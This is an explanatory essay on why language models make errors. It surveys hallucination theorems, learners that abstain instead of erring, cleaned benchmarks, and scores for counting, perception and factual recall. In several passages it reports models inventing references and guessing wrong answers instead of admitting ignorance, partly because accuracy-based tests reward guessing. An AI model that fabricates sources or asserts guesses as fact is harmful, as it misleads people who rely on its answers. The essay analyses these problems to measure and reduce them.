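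Country capitals appear often in the training data, so their singleton rate is practically zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. Models do rarely get capitals wrong, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives no upper limit on a model's errors. For example, few references to books and articles should be singletons, because a published work usually appears on several web pages and in other works' bibliographies, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The invented references in Deloitte's report are probably also errors of this kind, which better systems could avoid.

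### The earlier theorem and the idea of innovation

The singleton limit first appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), for a simpler setting in which a model cannot abstain and produces statements unprompted, such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Kalai and Vempala showed that the model's rate of false statements is at least the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration, apart from small corrections. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, then about half of the lunches that a calibrated model describes should be false.

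This result requires far more false statements than true ones, and it requires every statement missing from the training data to be equally likely to be true. The second condition fails when people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can then correctly infer lunches it has never read about. Kalai and Vempala also use a stricter measure of miscalibration than δ. They group statements by the probability the model gives them, compare each probability with the average true probability in its group, and add up the differences.

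Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model can't avoid false statements just by giving up calibration. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A model trained only on true statements can hallucinate only if it innovates. The paper proves that, conversely, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. If at most one in 10,000 of the statements outside the training data is true, then with a probability of at least 99%, at least 99% of the model's new output is false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

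Das and Srivastava's limit depends on how much of the output is new, so it does not weaken merely because the training set grows. Without an additional assumption about how often the missing facts occur, Kalai and Vempala's limit does weaken as the training set grows, and it eventually vanishes.

The theorem covers less than the word "innovation" suggests, because it still assumes that nothing in the training data makes one missing statement more likely than another. That assumption fails for a model that has learned to add, which can correctly state a sum it has never seen, and for a mug counter, which can correctly count the mugs in an unfamiliar cupboard. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment with simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the share of texts that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether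 each text could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors.

### How models escape the limits

Changing how often a model says things can overcome all the limits that involve calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on small models and made-up biographies. In a training set with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. This made T5-Small less calibrated, as intended, and its rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. For two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

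This improvement is smaller for someone who needs a particular fact. It appeared when the models generated biographies without being given a name. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for a named person's details, repetition left its error rate roughly unchanged, while ordinary training continued to lower it slowly. The model seems to have produced fewer false biographies mainly because it wrote more often about people it had learned well.

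Abstention avoids errors in a way that better serves someone asking a specific question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Adding "I don't know" to the training data is not enough by itself to produce this behavior. A calibrated model copies how often the writers of those texts abstained, and a writer may know a birthday that the model has never seen. To abstain when it lacks the information, the model has to depart from the pattern in its training data, which requires post-training or some other change. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstention by giving it no credit, and they tried scoring rules that state the penalty for errors.

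A model that can search may not need to abstain when its training data lacks a fact, because it can look the fact up. But some facts are not written down anywhere, and the search result is another output that may be wrong.

### Learners that never err

Abstaining is useful only if the learner does it on the right questions. For some simple problems, a learner can answer most questions, abstain on the rest, and never make a mistake.

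Suppose a sign in a photograph is legible exactly when its letters exceed a fixed height, and a program that judges legibility has to learn that height. Its examples are two illegible signs, with letters 12 and 18 pixels high, and two legible ones, at 25 and 60 pixels. The cutoff must lie between 18 and 25, so the program can safely answer "illegible" up to 18 pixels and "legible" from 25 upwards, and abstain in between. An ordinary learner might put the cutoff in the middle, at 21.5, and answer every time. It would then get some signs near the cutoff wrong without warning.

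More examples shrink the gap quickly. Suppose 99 examples and one new sign come at random from the same source. The new sign can fall in the gap only if it's closer to the true cutoff than every other sign on its side. At most two of the 100 signs fit that description, one on each side, and any of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one. The program therefore abstains with probability at most 2%.

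*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) gave a general definition of this kind of learning. A learner is reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only when the right answer is yes and "no" only when it is no. A program that always outputs "I don't know" would meet this condition, so the learner must also be useful, meaning that with high probability its program abstains on only a small share of inputs. Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, the standard at the time, instead allowed a small share of wrong answers.

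Rivest and Sloan wanted learned concepts to serve as parts of harder ones. Their example is a simplified version of the US tax definition of a dependent, which combines conditions on support, income, age, family relationship and college attendance. A teacher first teaches simple parts, such as "under 19 or in college", and later the concepts that use them. In the later lessons, the learner has to work out for itself whether each example satisfies the earlier parts. If it has learned those parts only approximately, it may get one wrong and draw a false conclusion from a correct example.

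To solve this, the learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far, instead of picking one. In a later lesson, it uses an example only if all the remaining rules for each earlier part agree about it, which ensures that every part it relies on is correct. The finished program might abstain on a very unusual case, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. It can also identify which part caused the abstention, so the teacher knows where more examples are needed. Systems that build conclusions on elementary outputs would benefit greatly from the same property.

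Rivest and Sloan's definition requires every answer to be correct, whatever the input, but it keeps the share of abstentions small only when inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. After a distribution shift, the program would still make no errors, but it might abstain nearly all the time. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. In its framework, an adversary may choose the inputs, and the learner receives the right answer whenever it abstains, but must keep its total number of abstentions below a fixed limit.

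One of their examples is a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present and another, the peacemaker, is absent. The owner doesn't know who these two are and wants to predict fights from the list of patrons present. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner predicts only when all remaining pairs give the same result. Otherwise it abstains and sees what happens, which rules out at least one pair, so it abstains at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the result for each group of patrons could abstain 1,024 times, once for every possible group.

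However, avoiding all mistakes can require many abstentions. Li and colleagues consider rules that require several yes-or-no conditions, chosen from a list of n, to hold at once. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never err may have to abstain a number of times that grows like 2 to the power n/2. For n = 40, that means at most 41 mistakes, compared with on the order of a million abstentions.

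*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the tradeoff between how often a learner errs and how often it answers, when all the examples are labelled correctly. A learner that must never err can do no better than to answer wherever all the rules that fit the examples agree, and abstain elsewhere. Where two of these rules disagree, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong. A learner that may make a few errors can answer more often.

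### The assumption behind zero errors

All of these guarantees assume that the true rule belongs to a family of rules fixed before learning starts. The legibility program considers only rules with a single cutoff. But letters 900 pixels high may run off the edge of the photograph, making the sign unreadable. The program would still answer "legible", because every cutoff between 18 and 25 gives that answer. If its examples had included one such photograph, no cutoff would have fitted them all, and we could have seen that the assumption was false. We can't see this from the four actual examples, because a single cutoff fits them.

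A wrong label can do similar damage by eliminating the true rule. Rivest and Sloan note that their method can tolerate a little noise, with somewhat weaker guarantees. The standard "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework covers only learners that can represent the truth exactly. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes that requirement.

The other remedy is to consider a wider family. If the legibility program also allows for an upper limit on letter height, it no longer makes the mistake at 900 pixels. But it must now abstain on any sign with letters taller than 60 pixels, the tallest that anyone read in its examples. Each widening makes the assumption safer but the program less useful. For a mug counter, it's hard to see how anyone could choose the family well. Nobody can list all the weight settings of a large network that fit its training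 photographs, or say whether any of them would count the mugs in every cupboard correctly.

If the family includes every possible rule, the learner can answer only the questions whose answers it has already seen. Birthdays are an example, because any date remains possible for a person the training data never mention. The singleton rate then estimates the share of birthday questions on which a learner must abstain to avoid all errors. A calibrated model that answers those questions anyway will get nearly all of them wrong.

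## Tests of simple perception, counting and reasoning

We can't work out from theory how often a particular system will miscount mugs, so we have to test it. Testing on easy questions is difficult because a system's mistakes can be wrongly blamed on the questions. By early 2025, leading language models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and some developers had stopped reporting the score. The common view was that the models had mastered the material and that the remaining errors came from faulty questions. If that was wrong, up to one answer in twenty was a real mistake that people were overlooking.

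### Cleaning the answer keys

For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up questions from 15 old tests. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, correcting wrong answer keys and discarding faulty questions. They call the cleaned tests "platinum benchmarks" and intended them to be tests on which a perfect system would score 100%.

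They discarded 26 of 300 GSM8K questions and corrected the answer to one more. One discarded problem begins with ten stalls of cows but later divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". In one question from SVAMP, a similar set of problems, you had 14 bags of cookies and have to work out how many bags you have, but the answer key gave 2. They discarded the highest share of questions, 352 of 600, from the set about photographs, partly because the photographs came in pairs and they rejected both if either was ambiguous.

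The models still made real mistakes after the cleaning. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, but only from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, so about half of the apparent GSM8K errors were the models' own. None of the 24 models answered all 274 remaining GSM8K questions correctly. In a pronoun test, someone regrets stirring coffee with a pen "because it got full of ink", and most models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

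Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737 buses, then rounded up to 738, reasoning that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems with a prime number as the answer. Three other models, when asked which of two events in a passage happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. Their average scores on reading tests did not show this weakness. A user who trusts a model to answer reading questions may therefore be relying on it for a specific type that it nearly always gets wrong.

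Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If the key is wrong on 15 of a test's 300 questions, a perfect system scores 95%, and a system that scores 97% must have given the key's wrong answer at least six times. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes this problem in tests that ask which meaning a word has in a sentence. Once systems passed 90%, errors in the key determined their ranking. Successive corrections to the key raised the scores of leading language models by ten points. Wrong labels had also harmed the training of older systems, three of which improved by several points after retraining on corrected labels.

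The platinum scores cover models available in January 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The best recent evidence on simple tasks comes from a test that Google DeepMind published in November 2026.

### Sixteen right answers

Humanity's First Exam consists of 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each prompt is meant to test a single skill, such as counting objects, reading distorted text, following a drawn arrow or reversing a string of letters. A family has one original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that require the same skill. In one family, each picture shows coloured lettering, and the model has to name the colours of particular letters, such as the third letter of each word or every vowel.

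Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts and had four people try each seed. They kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its seed, which left 251 families. They then checked these for ambiguous pictures or wording, wrong answers in the key, problems with the automatic marking, and variants that changed the task. The check eliminated another 115 families, nearly half of those that had passed the human test, as unfit for measuring reliability. This suggests that a clean answer key takes a lot of work even when the questions are new.

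The team tested 18 models without tools such as web search or code, and each model attempted each prompt six times. Let c be the number of correct attempts. The scores imagine drawing four of the six attempts at random. Pass@4 and pass^4 are then the chances of at least one success and of four:

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when a is smaller than b. C(6, 4) is 15. With five correct attempts out of six, pass@4 is 100% but pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. With four correct attempts, pass^4 is 1/15, or about 7%.

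The family scores apply the same idea to 16 attempts, four for each of the four prompts. Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of the 16 is correct, and family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 are:

family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^4 = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

Here a₁ to a₄ are the pass@4 scores of the four prompts, and b₁ to b₄ are their pass^4 scores. The published results are averages of these scores over all families.

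The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and all five had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest-ranked model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 98.8% on family pass@4 and 18.6% on family pass^4.

Family pass@4 requires only one correct answer to any of four different questions, so a model that always fails one prompt and always solves the other three scores 100%. I therefore don't think near-perfect scores on this measure support Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. The pass@4 scores for single prompts are better evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.9% on single-prompt pass@4, barely above its 97.8% for single attempts, so it failed almost every time on about 2% of the prompts.

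### Errors that repeat

GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are right 97.8% of the time, and all 16 of its answers are right on 92.4% of prompts. If each answer independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, the probability of 16 right answers would be 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. The actual score is much higher because the model's errors are concentrated on a few prompts.

At the other extreme, suppose the model always gets a given prompt right or always gets it wrong. A family then requires only four independent successes, so the expected score is 0.978⁴, or 91.5%. This is close to the actual score, so GPT-6.2 Astra mostly repeats the same mistakes, like the steady counter in the first section.

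The table compares four models' family pass^4 scores with two predictions. The first treats all 16 answers as independent. The second uses the model's average pass^4 on single prompts, which already reflects repeated errors, and assumes only that the four prompts in a family are independent.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Actual family pass^4 | Prediction with 16 independent answers | Prediction with four independent prompts |
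|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 48.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 22.9% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 7.7% |

For the top 12 models, the actual score is only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points above the second prediction. Failing one prompt is therefore only a weak sign that a model will fail the others in the family. When one of these models made any error in a family, it usually erred on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on all six attempts. This makes it harder to certify a class such as "colours of letters in a picture", because the failures don't match the categories a person would choose.

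Some models are less consistent than GPT-6.2 Astra. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes answered correctly.

Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Across all 18, 78 of 108 attempts at that variant were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 attempts at the rest of the family. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested 24 models on 522 visual tasks, found that when five or more models failed a task, typically about 80% of them failed for the same reason.

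Kelly and colleagues had checked that family by hand for ambiguity, which matters because a result like 15 failures out of 18 makes the answer key look suspicious. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns against treating agreement between models as proof that a key is wrong, because models can share knowledge gaps or misread a question in the same way. The researchers checked three questions from a graduate-level science test by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one. Using models to find suspect questions, as Vendrow and colleagues did, is efficient, but a person still has to settle each case.

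### Pictures and extra reasoning

About 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam were errors of visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. These shares are approximate, because an AI model assigned the causes and a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases. They also depend on the mix of questions, since 58% of the prompts included a picture. Scoring text and picture questions separately avoids that problem. The top nine models had family pass^4 scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures.

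In 173 of the 303 cases in which a model miscounted on a prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An error that small can be acceptable when a shop counts mugs, but not when a pharmacist counts tablets. For measurements, the error rate depends on the tolerance. In *PlotGround* (2026), a test of reading values from scientific graphs, the best model came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of 1,119 questions, but within 2% on only 73.8%.

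Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. When Kelly and colleagues raised this setting from low to high for Gemini 4 Carbon, its family pass^4 rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from maths and symbol tasks, where the score rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision tasks, it rose from 66.8% to 69.9%.

The same pattern held across the 18 models. Extra reasoning raised family pass^4 by an average of 28.5 points on tasks with strict rules about the form of the answer, but by only 1.9 points on object counting, the smallest gain of the 20 skills. Some models gained almost nothing overall. Gemini 4 Neon used about twelve times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but scored 85.8% at the highest and 86.8% at the lowest, a difference well within sampling error. Turning reasoning off completely,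 however, lowered scores sharply. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% without reasoning, 36.6% with a little and 44.7% with a lot.

A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model work with what it has already taken from the picture, but doesn't reliably recover what it missed. An example in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. Models were shown a picture full of coloured rings and asked how many had exactly the same colour as a marked one. The right answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts, and Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16. The totals were wrong even though the models' written reasoning contained detailed counts based on coordinates. Su and colleagues note that such examples don't show how common the problem is, or that reasoning causes it.

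In another of their pictures, a speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", and the four models shown read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. Substituting a word that makes more sense would often help with blurred text, but it is dangerous with part numbers, unusual surnames and anything else where the unexpected spelling is the right one. Neither asking again nor comparing the four models' answers would have revealed the mistake.

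### How the choice of questions affects the score

These scores don't measure how often models get ordinary simple questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. They did this to leave out questions that every model already answered correctly, but those are a large part of what people ask.

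Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary questions, and a group of older models fails at least once on 400 of them. A new model gets 100 of the 10,000 wrong, including 80 of those 400. Its error rate is 1% on all the questions but 20% on a test made from the 400. We can't calculate the first rate from the second without knowing how many questions were left out of the test and how often the model gets those wrong.

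This selection also complicates comparisons between old and new models. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so their mistakes did not affect which prompts were chosen. GPT-5.5 was one of the five models used to select the seeds, and it scored 51.7% on family pass^4. Part of the gap between that score and GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% may exist because the questions were chosen for being difficult for GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, rather than because models have improved.

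Other tests of basic vision show how much scores depend on which questions are chosen. HumanSightBench has 2,876 questions, each of which three people answered correctly, but Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered. They counted a question as solved if a model got it right at least once in three attempts. Even on this lenient measure, the best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6% of the questions, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra was right on 96.8% of single attempts.

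The contrast is greater for GPT-5.5. It was right on 84.5% of single attempts in Humanity's First Exam, but solved only nine of the 85 problems in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1% on those problems. All three tests use questions that people find easy, so "easy for people" is too vague a class of outputs to have a single error rate.

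How easy a task is for people is also a poor guide to how well models will do it. On the original set of 315 seeds in Humanity's First Exam, people were right 84% of the time on vision and 76% on maths and symbol tasks. They worked with only pen and paper, and made slips such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. The 18 models were tested on the 136 seeds that survived and did better on maths and symbols (98%) than on vision (83%). On these seeds, models did slightly worse where all four people had been right (89%) than where one person had been wrong (93%).

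### Task types without errors

Even the best model made errors in every broad task type in Humanity's First Exam. The highest score was on maths and symbol tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on family pass^4 over 40 families. In HumanSightBench, the highest score on any of the 21 skills was 92.6%, for recognising grids.

Some models get perfect scores on the platinum benchmarks, mainly on the simplest arithmetic. The table lists six of the cleaned tests and the number of models, out of 24, that made no errors on each.

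| Task | Questions | Models with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems with one operation (SingleOp) | 150 | 19 |
| Word problems with one equation (SingleEq) | 100 | 22 |
| Word problems with several operations (MultiArith) | 171 | 16 |
| Counting objects listed in a sentence | 191 | 7 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 274 | 0 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 195 | 0 |

At least one model fell short of a perfect score on each of the 15 tests. Seven models got perfect scores on the counting test, but it used text, so their scores are not evidence that they could count objects in a photograph. The best models made six errors on 248 yes-or-no questions about photographs.

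These samples are small for a claim of near-perfect reliability. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would still answer 150 questions without an error about one time in twenty. Pooling only the tests without errors gives a larger sample, but a biased one. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors on ten of the 15 tests, which together contain 1,851 questions. But those ten were grouped only after the results were known, and the total excludes the five tests on which o1 did make errors.

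## Tests of factual recall and of admitting ignorance

Closed-book tests consist of short questions with a single right answer, and the model can't search the web. A photograph contains everything needed to count the mugs in it, but a model can't work out a fact it never learned, so its best response is to admit that it doesn't know. The tests measure both recall and whether the model admits ignorance when it should.

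SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 such questions. One is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave the test to two small OpenAI models. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 79% wrong and GPT-5-mini got 57% wrong. Neither is good enough to build on, but GPT-5-mini is clearly the safer of the two, which its accuracy score alone doesn't show. A useful test result therefore needs to include the shares of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined.

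### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test that combines the three numbers in one score. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the heating value of a certain kind of coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

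Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, and its hallucination rate are

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. A model that declined every question would also score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

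The hallucination rate is easy to misread, because it leaves out the right answers. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, not the share of its answers that are wrong. The difference can be large, as these invented results for 1,000 questions show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 300 |
| Wrong | 80 | 140 |
| Declined | 20 | 560 |
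| Omniscience Index | 82 | 16 |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 8% | 14% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 8% | 32% |

Model A has four times the hallucination rate of Model B, yet an answer from Model B is about four times as likely to be wrong. The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. If Model B learned the correct answers to 500 of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 70% with no additional errors. Someone who uses the answers in a later step needs both the last row of the table and the answer rate.

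The first published results show the same thing in real models. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the final one excludes partly correct answers.

| Model (2025) | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
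| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 got the same number of questions right, but GPT-5 guessed far more often on the rest. If two models are equally accurate, the one with the lower hallucination rate always gives fewer wrong answers. When accuracy differs, a lower hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are more reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5.

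### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67. The difference between them means that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, so its hallucination rate is near 57%.

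Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. That rate counts only the questions it failed to get right, so it gave wrong answers to fewer than 4% of all questions. But settings of Claude Fable 5.2 take the top three places on the index, and the third scores 64. Gemini 4 Carbon can't have scored higher than that, so it can't have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right, and it must have declined or only partly answered roughly a third or more. A user who can look up the missing answers elsewhere would probably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, while someone who has no other source and can tolerate some errors might prefer Claude Fable 5.2.

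A low hallucination rate is not evidence that a model knows many facts. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models generally know fewer facts.

The best index has risen quickly. It was 4.8 in November 2025, and on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the version with the old questions, it had reached 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but removing easy questions lowered most models' scores, so an easier test can't explain the rise to 67. However, the result for Claude Fable 5.2 belongs to a system rather than to one model, because it used a "default fallback" setting. As Artificial Analysis (2026) explained for the earlier Fable 5.1, this setting sends requests flagged by safety filters to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5.

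These percentages don't measure how well models recall ordinary facts. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested them on models from several developers to keep the test difficult. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas case from 1963. A model that gets 12% of such questions wrong may be wrong far less often about the capital of France or the year the Second World War ended.

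The marking also adds some error. The marking model is instructed to reject "1.5" when the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, but to accept 1.75 metres as the height of a man who is 1.73 metres tall. Memorised test questions seem to be a smaller problem. The company has published a tenth of its questions, and 86 models scored on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

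### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about one time in 365, so guessing gains a little on average and declining gains nothing. Developers who choose between two versions of a model by accuracy will tend to choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench's marking guide may give such a reply a lower score (3 or 4 points out of 10) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

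A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q − L(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if

q > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of 1, as does the "net score" that Kalai and colleagues cite from the system card (the developer's report of test results) for Claude Opus 4.6. That penalty may suit a quiz, but it is too low for a pharmacist naming a dose, because it rewards answering with a 51% chance of being right.

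Separate hallucination tests may not change much if the best-known rankings still use accuracy, so Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise errors. Artificial Analysis has moved some way in this direction. Its overall ranking gives the test's accuracy a weight of 10% and its hallucination rate a weight of 5%, with lower rates scoring better. Guessing helps a model's score less as the model knows more, because each error is counted against the smaller number of questions it has not answered correctly. For a model with 60% right answers and no errors, one more guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 56% likely to be right. At 80% right answers, the threshold is 71%.

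### Stating the penalty in advance

Kalai and colleagues also used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to test a simple method of reducing errors. A model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines to answer. The table shows how this check changed the results of four models, with the shares of wrong and declined answers calculated from the published average scores.

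| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Errors fell by about two-thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But accuracy fell for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Between 13% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 37% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the answers that passed the check were still wrong, since it can't detect a mistake that a model makes both times.

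In the next part of the experiment, each question came with its scoring rule, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. The penalties were 0, 1, 3 and 9. When the penalty was zero, the instructions were to always make a best guess, and the check chose the better of two answers instead of declining. With open rubrics, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, so scoring by accuracy alone was no longer a reason to avoid it.

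GPT-5-mini and o4-mini also changed places. When both were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it declined questions, not because its recall was worse.

Stating the rule helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, and would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 9, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90%, and a negative score means that fewer than 90% of a model's answers were right. Errors in the answer key can't explain the negative scores. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's key is wrong, and at that rate a perfect model would still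 score about 0.70 at a penalty of 9.

The models may have overestimated their chances, or they may have judged them correctly and applied the rule badly. The scores don't show which, and this is one reason to ask models for their confidence as a number. The experiment is also weak evidence about everyday use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely mention a penalty when they ask a question.

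### Follow-up questions and web search

Many errors come up in longer conversations, where a model makes dozens of claims that the user didn't specifically ask for. HalluHard tests this with 950 starting questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The model must cite sources for its claims, and a second model plays the user by asking two follow-up questions. In the first three subjects, an automatic judge takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited source, and reads it to check whether it supports the claim. In programming, the judge looks for software packages and functions that don't exist.

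Claude Opus 4.5 failed on an average of 60.0% of this test without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned on, failed on 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. The benefit of search varied with the subject, and on legal cases GPT-5.2 failed slightly more often with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

In these figures, a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, and a whole programming answer counts as one if it contains even one invented function. The figures therefore don't measure the share of statements that are false. The judge can also be wrong. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

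Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing misreported ones. On research questions, it reduced GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but the share of claims that lacked support in the source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. This share remained high partly because models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. With search, Deloitte might have avoided most of its nonexistent references, but a reader would still have had to check what the real ones contained.

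For short questions, search works far better. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, close to the limit set by errors in the benchmark's answer key.

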